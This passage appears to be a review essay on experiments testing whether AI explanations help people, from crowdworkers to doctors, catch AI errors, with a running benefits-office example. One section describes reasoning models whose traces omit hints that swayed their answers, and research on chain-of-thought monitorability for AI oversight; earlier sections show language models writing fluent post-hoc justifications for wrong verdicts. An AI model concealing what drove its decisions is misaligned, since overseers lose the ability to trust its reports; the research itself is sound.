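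Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to improve the highlights. The first was to also highlight words that pointed to the opposite answer when the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. The second was to replace the software's highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had picked. For beer reviews, 70% of people who saw both improvements called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores, but the people who saw both were no more accurate.

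The LSAT explanations made mistakes particularly hard to catch. The researchers condensed explanations for right answers from a preparation book and wrote arguments for wrong answers in the same tone and at similar length. A reader could catch a mistake only by finding the flaw in the logic, which may take as much work as answering the question. Few participants seem to have looked for such flaws on any of the tasks. In a sample of participants' own accounts, 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

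### Other tasks, and an exception

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between two possible classifications for cases from real datasets. According to *Explain To Decide*, people decided more accurately with an AI prediction than without one, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

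Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, designed several forms of explanation around cognitive principles and tested them in a game called Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task. The explanations didn't reduce the errors people made by relying too heavily on the system, and sometimes increased them. Yet people worked faster with explanations and, according to a summary of the work, were often more accurate. Persuasive reasons had the same mixed effect in the made-up benefits office. Such explanations might suit an office that wants claims decided quickly, but they would be a poor choice for one that employs the reviewer to catch mistakes.

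The main exception is a maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. A simulated AI recommended an exit, and the researchers varied how hard the maze was and how easy the explanation was to check. They avoided tasks with only two answers because someone guessing at random would accept half of the wrong recommendations, which would make changes in overreliance harder to see. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking easy compared with solving the maze.

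These results needn't conflict with those of Bansal and colleagues, since a line through a maze is much easier to check than a highlighted word in a beer review. It remains uncertain how many real decisions resemble a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that predictions and explanations for a maze are similar in structure to those an AI would give in chess.

### When the AI is wrong half the time

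An explanation might also lead people to abandon a correct judgement. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested for this with 200 people from Prolific, another site for recruiting paid participants. For each of 12 cars, participants judged whether it was worth more or less than $15,000, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The software also showed 102 of them how much individual features of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on half the cars.

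Because there were two possible answers and the AI was right half the time, following it more often would neither help nor harm on average, so accuracy depended entirely on how well participants told right advice from wrong. Across both groups, participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice about 1.0 times in 12 cars, and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times. On average, the advice left them with slightly fewer correct answers than they started with. But these are counts rather than rates, and people who are mostly right at first have more chances to switch wrongly than to switch well.

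The correlations that Matschak and colleagues report imply that, over the 12 cars, people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches and about 0.1 more helpful ones than people who didn't. With 200 participants, differences of that size could easily be due to chance, so the randomised comparison suggests harm but doesn't establish it.

Matschak and colleagues base their main claim on a questionnaire that participants filled in after the task. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both views were associated with more harmful switches. But among people with similar views of its competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. The researchers conclude that explanations help people scrutinise advice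 but also encourage them to defer to it, and that the second effect can outweigh the first.

This is plausible, but the researchers randomised only the explanations, not trust or perceived transparency. Someone who has just followed the AI several times may call it competent because they followed it. Matschak and colleagues also emphasise that they found clear routes from transparency to harmful switches but none to helpful ones. But perceived transparency had almost the same overall association with harmful switches (0.173) as with helpful ones (0.174), which looks more like a general readiness to follow advice than a particular weakness for bad advice.

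### Choosing not to look

Most experiments show people the explanation whether or not they want it, though a loan officer at work could choose not to open it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of who would default. Many of them could choose whether to see an explanation. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), called for 2,500 participants from Prolific, half of whom would have pay that depended on repayment.

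Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes a December 2025 version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, the gap in avoidance was about 10 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, so dislike of extra reading can't explain it.

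Chan sees this as wilful ignorance. A participant who learns that the AI has marked a borrower down for being a woman or non-White must either give up some expected bonus or knowingly profit from the penalty. Participants who saw such an explanation were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money. Discernment is hard to apply to these overrides. If the right recommendation is the most profitable one, they count as underreliance, but an institution that forbids discrimination would want its reviewers to make them.

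A second experiment removed the fairness problem and measured how much people would pay for an explanation. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's example, an AI labels a loan high risk and the borrower has a two-year gap in employment. An explanation would reveal whether the gap was the reason. Participants first said what they would pay for it, and then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate. The amount they would pay then fell by 25.6%, although the explanation should have become more valuable, because if the gap drove the label, the label is probably too pessimistic. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers took participants through this reasoning.

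This is a problem for the private-information account. Explanations improved decisions when participants had a relevant fact of their own, as that account predicts. But participants didn't foresee the benefit, and an optional explanation can't help an officer who never opens it. Experiments that display explanations automatically may therefore overstate how much the same explanations would help if officers had to click to see them.

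### Pooling the experiments

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) averages 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. In the beer-review experiment, a *g* of 0.2 would be about one percentage point of accuracy.

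| Person and AI together, compared with | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

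AI helped people, but on average an institution would have got better results by using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Reviewing a benefits claim is a decision task, because the officer chooses from a fixed set of options. People and AI together did significantly better in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than in decision tasks. But only 34 results came from creation tasks, so it isn't clear that the combination beat the better of the two alone in those tasks.

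Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in this analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to give them less attention. The evidence is weaker than that advice implies, because the analysis compares results with and without explanations across tasks that differ in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also say they had too few studies to detect whether explanations work better under some combinations of conditions than others.

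*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 27 articles on classification tasks. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, people performed only slightly better with AI that gave explanations than with AI that didn't. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed the influential features, similar examples, or what would have to change for the AI to give another answer.

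A much larger analysis appears to favour explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers on generative AI, read them and extracted the results, while the researchers audited a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The agents found 1,955 results in 420 papers. Overall, the results were similar to the earlier ones: people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

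That doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone catch errors, since people can also gain by following a stronger AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people most when it was stronger than they were. They call comparisons of this kind exploratory, didn't correct for the number they ran, and warn that the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

Pooled accuracy can also hide changes in how often reviewers catch the AI's errors, which is their purpose. Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time, and reviewers accept 90% of its right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones. Suppose explanations raise those rates to 92% and 40%. Accuracy goes from 86.8% to 86.9%, so a meta-analysis of accuracy would show no effect, even though reviewers now catch 60% of the AI's errors instead of 70%.

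Pooling also mixes situations that may have little in common. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. For fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. For pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

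The average of −0.23 is about what one would get by giving 70% of the weight to cases where the AI was better alone and 30% to cases where the person was. If researchers had run more experiments with skilled people and mediocre AI, the average might have been positive. The average effect of explanations also depends on which tasks researchers choose. If they run ten tasks like beer reviews, because those are convenient, and one like a maze, the average mostly reflects the beer reviews.

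### From the laboratory to the benefits office

Some experiments on explanations ask people to predict what the AI will say, not to make a decision. Bansal and colleagues warn that doing well on such a proxy task can mislead about how explanations affect decisions. The experiments above do ask for decisions, but mostly on tasks chosen because they suit online work. People spent about 17 seconds judging each beer or book review. Bansal and colleagues also removed ambiguous reviews, because they couldn't score answers to reviews that had no clear right answer. An officer has to decide ambiguous claims too, and may never find out which of her decisions were wrong.

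Paid online workers also differ from officers in that they usually know nothing about a case beyond what is on the screen, so they have little chance to use an explanation to spot a missing fact. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies because earlier reviews had concentrated on traditional computer aids. They call automation bias a critical challenge in healthcare, law and public administration, and say research on its implications in modern AI-driven workplaces is limited.

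The AI in these experiments is also wrong far more often than most institutions would tolerate. Matschak and colleagues first built a model that was right on 98% of test cars. At that rate, only about one participant in five would have seen a mistake in 12 cars. They then altered the data until the AI was wrong half the time, and made its errors clear enough for people to identify. Experimenters need errors to measure how people respond to them. But if people check less when errors are rarer, as the account based on the effort of checking predicts, laboratory experiments will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch at work.

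The effect of low stakes on the results is harder to judge. Participants in the review tasks earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus for scoring above 90%. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect, or make them more reluctant to override a recommendation. Chan used real loans, and participants whose earnings depended on repayment left the explanation unread more often than the others.

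## Experiments with reasons written by language models

In the beer-review experiment, the same software classified the review and chose the highlights. A language model's written reason may not be linked to its answer in this way. The model can produce a fluent argument for either verdict, and even a true reason may have had no influence on the recommendation.

### A reason for either answer

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a model can write reasoning for either side of a moral question. The researchers took 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text, from a collection that labels the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. For each scenario, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images as well as text, wrote one chain of reasoning that ended in the labelled verdict and one that ended in the opposite verdict. People checked all 800 chains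 for missing steps, contradictions, invented details and incoherence, and the researchers regenerated any that failed. Half of the chains that passed ended in a verdict that was wrong by the collection's labels. Opposite answers are easier to defend on moral questions than in arithmetic, because people can reason carefully from different values to opposite conclusions.

A model can also explain away an inconvenient fact. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether a 28-year-old manager earned more than $108,000 a year. She worked only 28 hours a week, which ought to make such a high income less likely. GPT-4o predicted that she did earn that much, and wrote three versions of the reason. In the neutral version, it noted that executives often get bonuses and stock options. In a more persuasive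 version, it suggested that short hours could mean a high hourly wage, and in the most extreme version it called them "a strategic choice". The prompt told the model to answer first and explain afterwards, so none of these explanations could have influenced the answer that came with it.

### Plain and persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues then tested such explanations on 320 people from Prolific, 40 in each of eight groups. Half the participants predicted incomes, and half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. For each task, one group saw only these, and the other three also saw a neutral, persuasive or extreme explanation. For the extreme version, the researchers requested "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The AI was right on roughly 67–69% of the students and 72–76% of the incomes. Participants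 made six practice predictions and then 20 more, and learned the right answer after each one.

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations (*p* = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). The increase with the persuasive version was borderline, and the extreme version had even less effect, perhaps because readers balked at a manager "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Institutions would also be most likely to use the neutral version.

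The comparison between right and wrong predictions was exploratory. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw only the prediction. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more, which would explain why accuracy stayed flat. Under Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, if an AI is right 70% of the time, accepting five percentage points more of its predictions adds two points of accuracy. Accuracy falls by the same amount if the difference between acceptance of right and wrong predictions shrinks by about five points.

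The experiment could have missed a small effect on accuracy, because with 80 people per type of explanation and 20 decisions each, chance alone could produce a difference of about three percentage points. The experiment also provides only weak evidence that persuasive writing makes it harder to improve on the AI. Of the 160 people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, 49 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 37 of the 160 who saw one of the two persuasive versions. That difference isn't statistically significant.

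GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the three versions differed in style in much the same way as they had with GPT-4o. They therefore expect similar results with newer models, but they did not show participants the texts from those models.

### Narratives about bad forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also found that well-written explanations did not improve accuracy, but its readers were language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for people without technical training and made 2,730 judgments about a statistical model's forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. The same two language models had written the explanations, which were narratives describing how much each input, such as the previous week's consumption, contributed to the forecast. In the comparisons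 below, the judges always had those contributions as numbers, with or without a narrative.

| Task for the judging model | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in another experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
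| Recognise a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the fall in the last row was significant. The differences in the first four rows are no larger than chance might produce. Judges without narratives had the same information in both versions of the error task, yet they were right 41.7% of the time in one and 45.0% in the other.

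Lukassen and colleagues also report that narratives inflated confidence, but the evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. In one experiment, narratives significantly raised average confidence on a five-point scale, from 3.81 to 3.95. A narrative about a different week raised it to 3.90, just short of significance, so the judges may have responded more to the presence of text than to its content. In the other version of the task, confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not significant. Confidence had risen more, from 3.33 to 3.81, when the judges received the numerical contributions and the forecasting model's accuracy statistics.

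The corrupted forecasts are more relevant to review. The researchers changed the record of past consumption so that cold weeks looked too low and warm weeks too high, then ran the forecasting model on the false figures. A judge with some idea of how households use electricity could have noticed the error. If calling a forecast reliable counts as accepting it, narratives cut the judges' discernment from 25 points to about 13. The narratives were faithful in one sense, since they described what the forecasting model had done with the figures it received. The benefits software could likewise accurately describe how it added up two payslips even if they belonged to someone else.

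Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be more easily swayed than the language models they used as judges, but they did not test this. Their results apply most directly to an institution that has one language model review another's recommendations.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

Park and colleagues edited some of their sound chains of reasoning to omit a necessary step, contradict an earlier step or include a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Each of 800 people on Mechanical Turk read one chain and its verdict. They first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, both from 1 to 7.

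| Chain | Reported an error: right verdict | Reported an error: wrong verdict | Agreement: right verdict | Agreement: wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Step omitted | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

When the verdict was wrong, participants reported more errors in both flawed and sound chains. Subtracting the rate of reports in sound chains from the rate in flawed ones leaves 51 percentage points for contradictions when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. For omitted steps, the difference was 27 points when the verdict was right and 21 when it was wrong. People apparently treated a verdict they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning without getting much better at finding the planted flaw. However, a chain that reaches the wrong verdict may well rest on a premise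 they had reason to dispute, even if the checkers passed it.

When the chain of reasoning was sound, people's agreement ratings were 3.3 points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. When the chain was flawed, the gap narrowed to between 2.2 and 2.6 points, mainly because the flaws lowered agreement with right verdicts, while agreement with wrong verdicts was already low. These results complicate the idea that exposing bad reasoning helps people reject bad verdicts. But the participants could judge the scenario directly from the picture and text, and reviewers who depend more on the explanation might respond differently.

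Park and colleagues emphasise that participants who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who read sound reasoning chains. The two groups' average trust ratings were 3.12 and 3.23, compared with 1.99 among participants who reported an error. The researchers did not control who noticed errors, so some of this gap may arise because people who already distrusted the system were quicker to report a problem.

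The experiment randomly varied the wording of the reasoning. The share of participants who reported an error fell from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5% with confident phrases such as "without doubt". Trust and agreement hardly changed. The effect was clearest when the reasoning omitted a step. However, the averages seem to include reasoning without errors, so part of the fall may be a welcome reduction in false alarms.

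Omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to find. Park and colleagues gave six AI models the same task, and the models caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omitted steps. Omissions were also the most common error in chains the models wrote themselves, according to GPT-5.2, which the researchers used to classify the errors. The checking models caught 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error, and both prompts led to false alarms on 20% of sound chains. With a prompt written specifically to find omissions, they caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

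This matters for the private-information account, which depends on a reviewer noticing what the software left out. If the benefits officer doesn't already know about the claimant's job loss, a fluent explanation that omits it gives her no reason to ask about it.

### Evidence alongside the argument

The officer might do better if the software also gave her the documents. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people from Prolific used an AI system to check eight factual claims. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents it had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. All participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

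One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. To explain the verdict, it quoted a document that traced the claim to a distorted quotation. The original said that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. The AI's explanation of its certainty was much worse, because it counted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as support for the claim, although they came from a sentence denying that a professor had said it. A reader who opened the document could see that the first explanation was sound and that the second quoted a fragment out of context.

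| Explanation shown | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points | 55% |

Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong, but people who saw explanations read less (last column). They may have found what they needed faster, because the explanations quoted the documents and readers could compare the two. That would fit the cost-of-checking account. Or they may have checked less carefully and been lucky in the claims they saw. The experiment included only four right verdicts and four wrong ones, too few to tell which happened.

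It also can't show how much the evidence itself improved decisions, because every group had it. Warren and colleagues still make a good case that people will use evidence when it is easy to reach. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and participants said they had relied on the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else. In early trials, people read the documents and decided whether the claim was true, paying little attention to the AI. The researchers then asked participants instead whether to use the AI's verdict, and limited them to five minutes per claim. An institution that wants independent judgment might prefer the original setup.

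People use links to outside websites less. Warren and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time. Participants who saw sources still relied less on wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' credibility may have influenced participants more than their contents did, since the experimenters had chosen reliable sources. If so, invented references could make a model's answers seem just as credible.

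Kim and colleagues also studied inconsistencies within explanations, and Warren and colleagues cite their work as evidence that drawing attention to them can reduce overreliance. Several of Warren and colleagues' participants described using such cues. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others became suspicious when the explanation didn't match the documents. Park and colleagues' finding that people notice contradictions more readily than omissions is consistent with this, although contradictions also turned their participants against correct verdicts.

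People also judged the documents partly by appearance. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. Evidence, like an argument, can therefore persuade people who haven't checked it.

### Tools for finding the faulty step

A reasoning trace can run to more than a hundred steps, far more than an officer could check on every claim. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a tool to direct readers to the steps most likely to be wrong. It splits the trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual statements against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

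The two checks catch different mistakes. In one example, a model has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. Its logic and subtraction are correct, but it gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, so the answer is wrong. A reader who checks only the subtraction will miss the error. ReasonDiag marks the false date and draws lines to the later steps that depend on it.

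The researchers tested the automatic checks on 13 traces in which people had marked the errors sentence by sentence. ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were actually faulty. A simpler method, asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. At these rates, in a trace with ten faulty sentences, ReasonDiag would flag eight of them along with about 18 sound ones, while the simpler method would flag six or seven along with about nine sound ones. Chen and colleagues preferred to find more errors even if that meant more false alarms, arguing that a person can dismiss a false alarm quickly. But a busy officer who keeps checking flagged sentences and finding nothing wrong may start ignoring the flags.

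Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces. They rated its help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7 on average. One mathematics student used it to follow a wrong answer back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing it. Another participant noticed that a model gave a baseball statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established. But the study had no comparison group reading plain traces, so it doesn't show that the tool helped people find more errors.

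In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested Hippo, a prototype that lets people edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. Hippo displays the reasoning as a branching diagram of topics. Users can delete a branch, correct an assumption or answer a question before the model gives its final response. Compared with a simpler editable interface, 16 participants reported more control, better understanding, greater awareness of the model's assumptions and more confidence in their final decisions. Pang and colleagues designed Hippo for choices that involve personal trade-offs, such as where to travel in the spring, which often have no single right answer. Greater confidence may be welcome in such choices, but it isn't evidence that Hippo would help a benefits officer reject more wrong recommendations.

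Reviewers may not even see the trace. Chen and colleagues point out that products such as ChatGPT often summarise or hide the intermediate steps. The officer would then be reading a generated summary of generated text, which might leave out the step she needed to check.

### Whether the trace reports what mattered

These tools help people check what a trace contains, but testing whether it is faithful requires a different method. In one common test, used in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should show that influence.

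Suppose a benefits office tries this on 100 claims that its model would normally approve. It adds a note to each file saying that a senior officer favours rejection, and the model now rejects 30 of them. If the traces mention the note in ten of those cases and talk only about household income in the other 20, a simple measure of faithfulness is

$$
\frac{\text{switches in which the trace credits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}} = \frac{10}{30} \approx 33\%
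$$

Some models give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the office should also rerun the claims without the note. If five claims change to "reject" anyway, the note probably caused only about 25 of the 30 switches, and the estimate rises to 40%. The study's main conclusion, as its title indicates, is that the models didn't always disclose the hints they had used.

Researchers can also tamper with the trace, as Lanham and colleagues (2023) did in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. If they insert a mistake into a step and the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. But tampering can't reveal an influence that never appears in the text. A hint test measures only whether the model discloses an influence that the researchers chose, and the model may disclose other influences more or less readily.

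Faithfulness also matters to developers who read traces for signs that a model is misbehaving. They use the term "monitorability" for how well this works. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety" in the title of a paper. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. That is a reason to be cautious about relying on such a model's trace to expose an improper influence on a decision. But we can't infer from it how many wrong recommendations a reviewer would catch by reading the trace, because that also depends on the reviewer and the task.

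A reasoning trace that does not reflect how the model reached its verdict can still help a reviewer who checks whether its steps are sound, as Fok and Weld argued of explanations in general. Park and colleagues had themselves edited the flawed chains they showed readers, so those texts could not have produced the verdicts, yet most readers noticed the contradictions.

She can't use the trace to rule out that the model relied on a reason it left out. If the model is harsher on foreign claimants but writes only about income, every sentence in its trace could still be true. To find the bias, the office would have to run the same claims with different nationalities and compare the recommendations.

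## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Most people in the experiments so far knew little about the task beyond what was on the screen. A doctor can compare an AI's reasons with her training, so she may spot a flawed argument that would convince someone else. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that explicitly assessed how explanations affected clinicians' decisions, and classed the effect as positive in 23 and negative in one. But an average improvement can hide missed errors, and only six studies in the review explicitly assessed safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm.

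Two experiments published in 2026 examined correct and incorrect AI advice separately, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a language model's explanations did not measurably improve primary care physicians' accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions. In the other, radiologists did better when a language model explained its diagnosis step by step.

### Skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people as well as physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

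The 623 lay people each judged whether the skin in 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. They judged each photograph twice, once with the AI's advice and once without it. The advice came from an image classifier, which gave a verdict and a confidence score. Some participants saw only that. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that most influenced the verdict, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on ten of the 12.

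| Shown with the AI's verdict | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each photograph had only two possible answers, so anyone who got one wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with the AI. The table therefore shows how often people agreed with it. Compared with the confidence score alone, written explanations increased agreement with right verdicts by about 5 points and with wrong verdicts by 6.5. The increase for wrong verdicts was statistically significant, though not by much (*p* = 0.035). Agreement rose whether the AI was right or wrong, as the persuasion account predicts.

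The written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because each person saw five times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. If the same changes held for a weaker AI that was right less than about 61% of the time, the written explanations would leave people worse off than having no AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, similarly told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurt people more than a right one helped them, and that the average rose because the model was very good.

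The classifier made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V then had to justify it. When the classifier mistook one harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a standard warning sign. It seldom invented features, but it often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. Lay people were more inclined to follow written explanations than heat maps and similar images. When the AI was right, this preference was most noticeable where the dermatologists had rated the explanations poor.

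The 153 physicians had a much harder task. They named up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph in their own words, without a patient history or examination. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was smallest, at 17.7 points, when the advice came with a written explanation. That was 8.1 points less than the gain from the prediction and confidence score alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.268).

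Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the physicians probably had few correct diagnoses that the AI could change. Each saw two or three wrong predictions. If they did as well on those photographs as on the rest, a typical physician had about 0.3 correct diagnoses among them before seeing the AI's advice. Accuracy is also a flawed measure of resistance in a task with hundreds of possible answers, because a physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has accepted a wrong recommendation without becoming less accurate.

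Written explanations did improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could be useful even if accuracy doesn't change, because a doctor who knows she may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist. But only about a quarter of the physicians saw written explanations, so the estimate is imprecise.

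Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half judged each photograph before seeing it, as in commit-first review, and half saw it straight away. Seeing the advice first tended to make people more deferential, which Xu and colleagues define as giving right answers only when the AI was right. The share of lay people who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference wasn't significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those who saw written explanations. Each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so that increase amounts to about four people.

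Seeing the advice first made no difference to final accuracy in either group, but participants who did so then had to reconsider each photograph with the advice hidden. A benefits officer who opens a claim already marked "reject" doesn't normally reconsider it with the mark hidden, so the experiment may understate the effect that seeing advice first has in the workplace.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

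In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and one or two scans. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a step-by-step explanation, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each.

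Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, which had no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Neither those who saw a single diagnosis nor those who saw a list of diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the control group.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. If so, the radiologists should have rejected more of its wrong diagnoses. The table gives their acceptance rates. The first two rows combine the reported results for sound and faulty explanations, using the size of each group and the number of cases the AI got right.

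| Format of the advice | AI right | Average length | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 63 words | 89% | 28% | 61 points |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 189 words | 92% | 30% | 62 points |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 209 words | 75–88% | 63–80% | At most 24 points |

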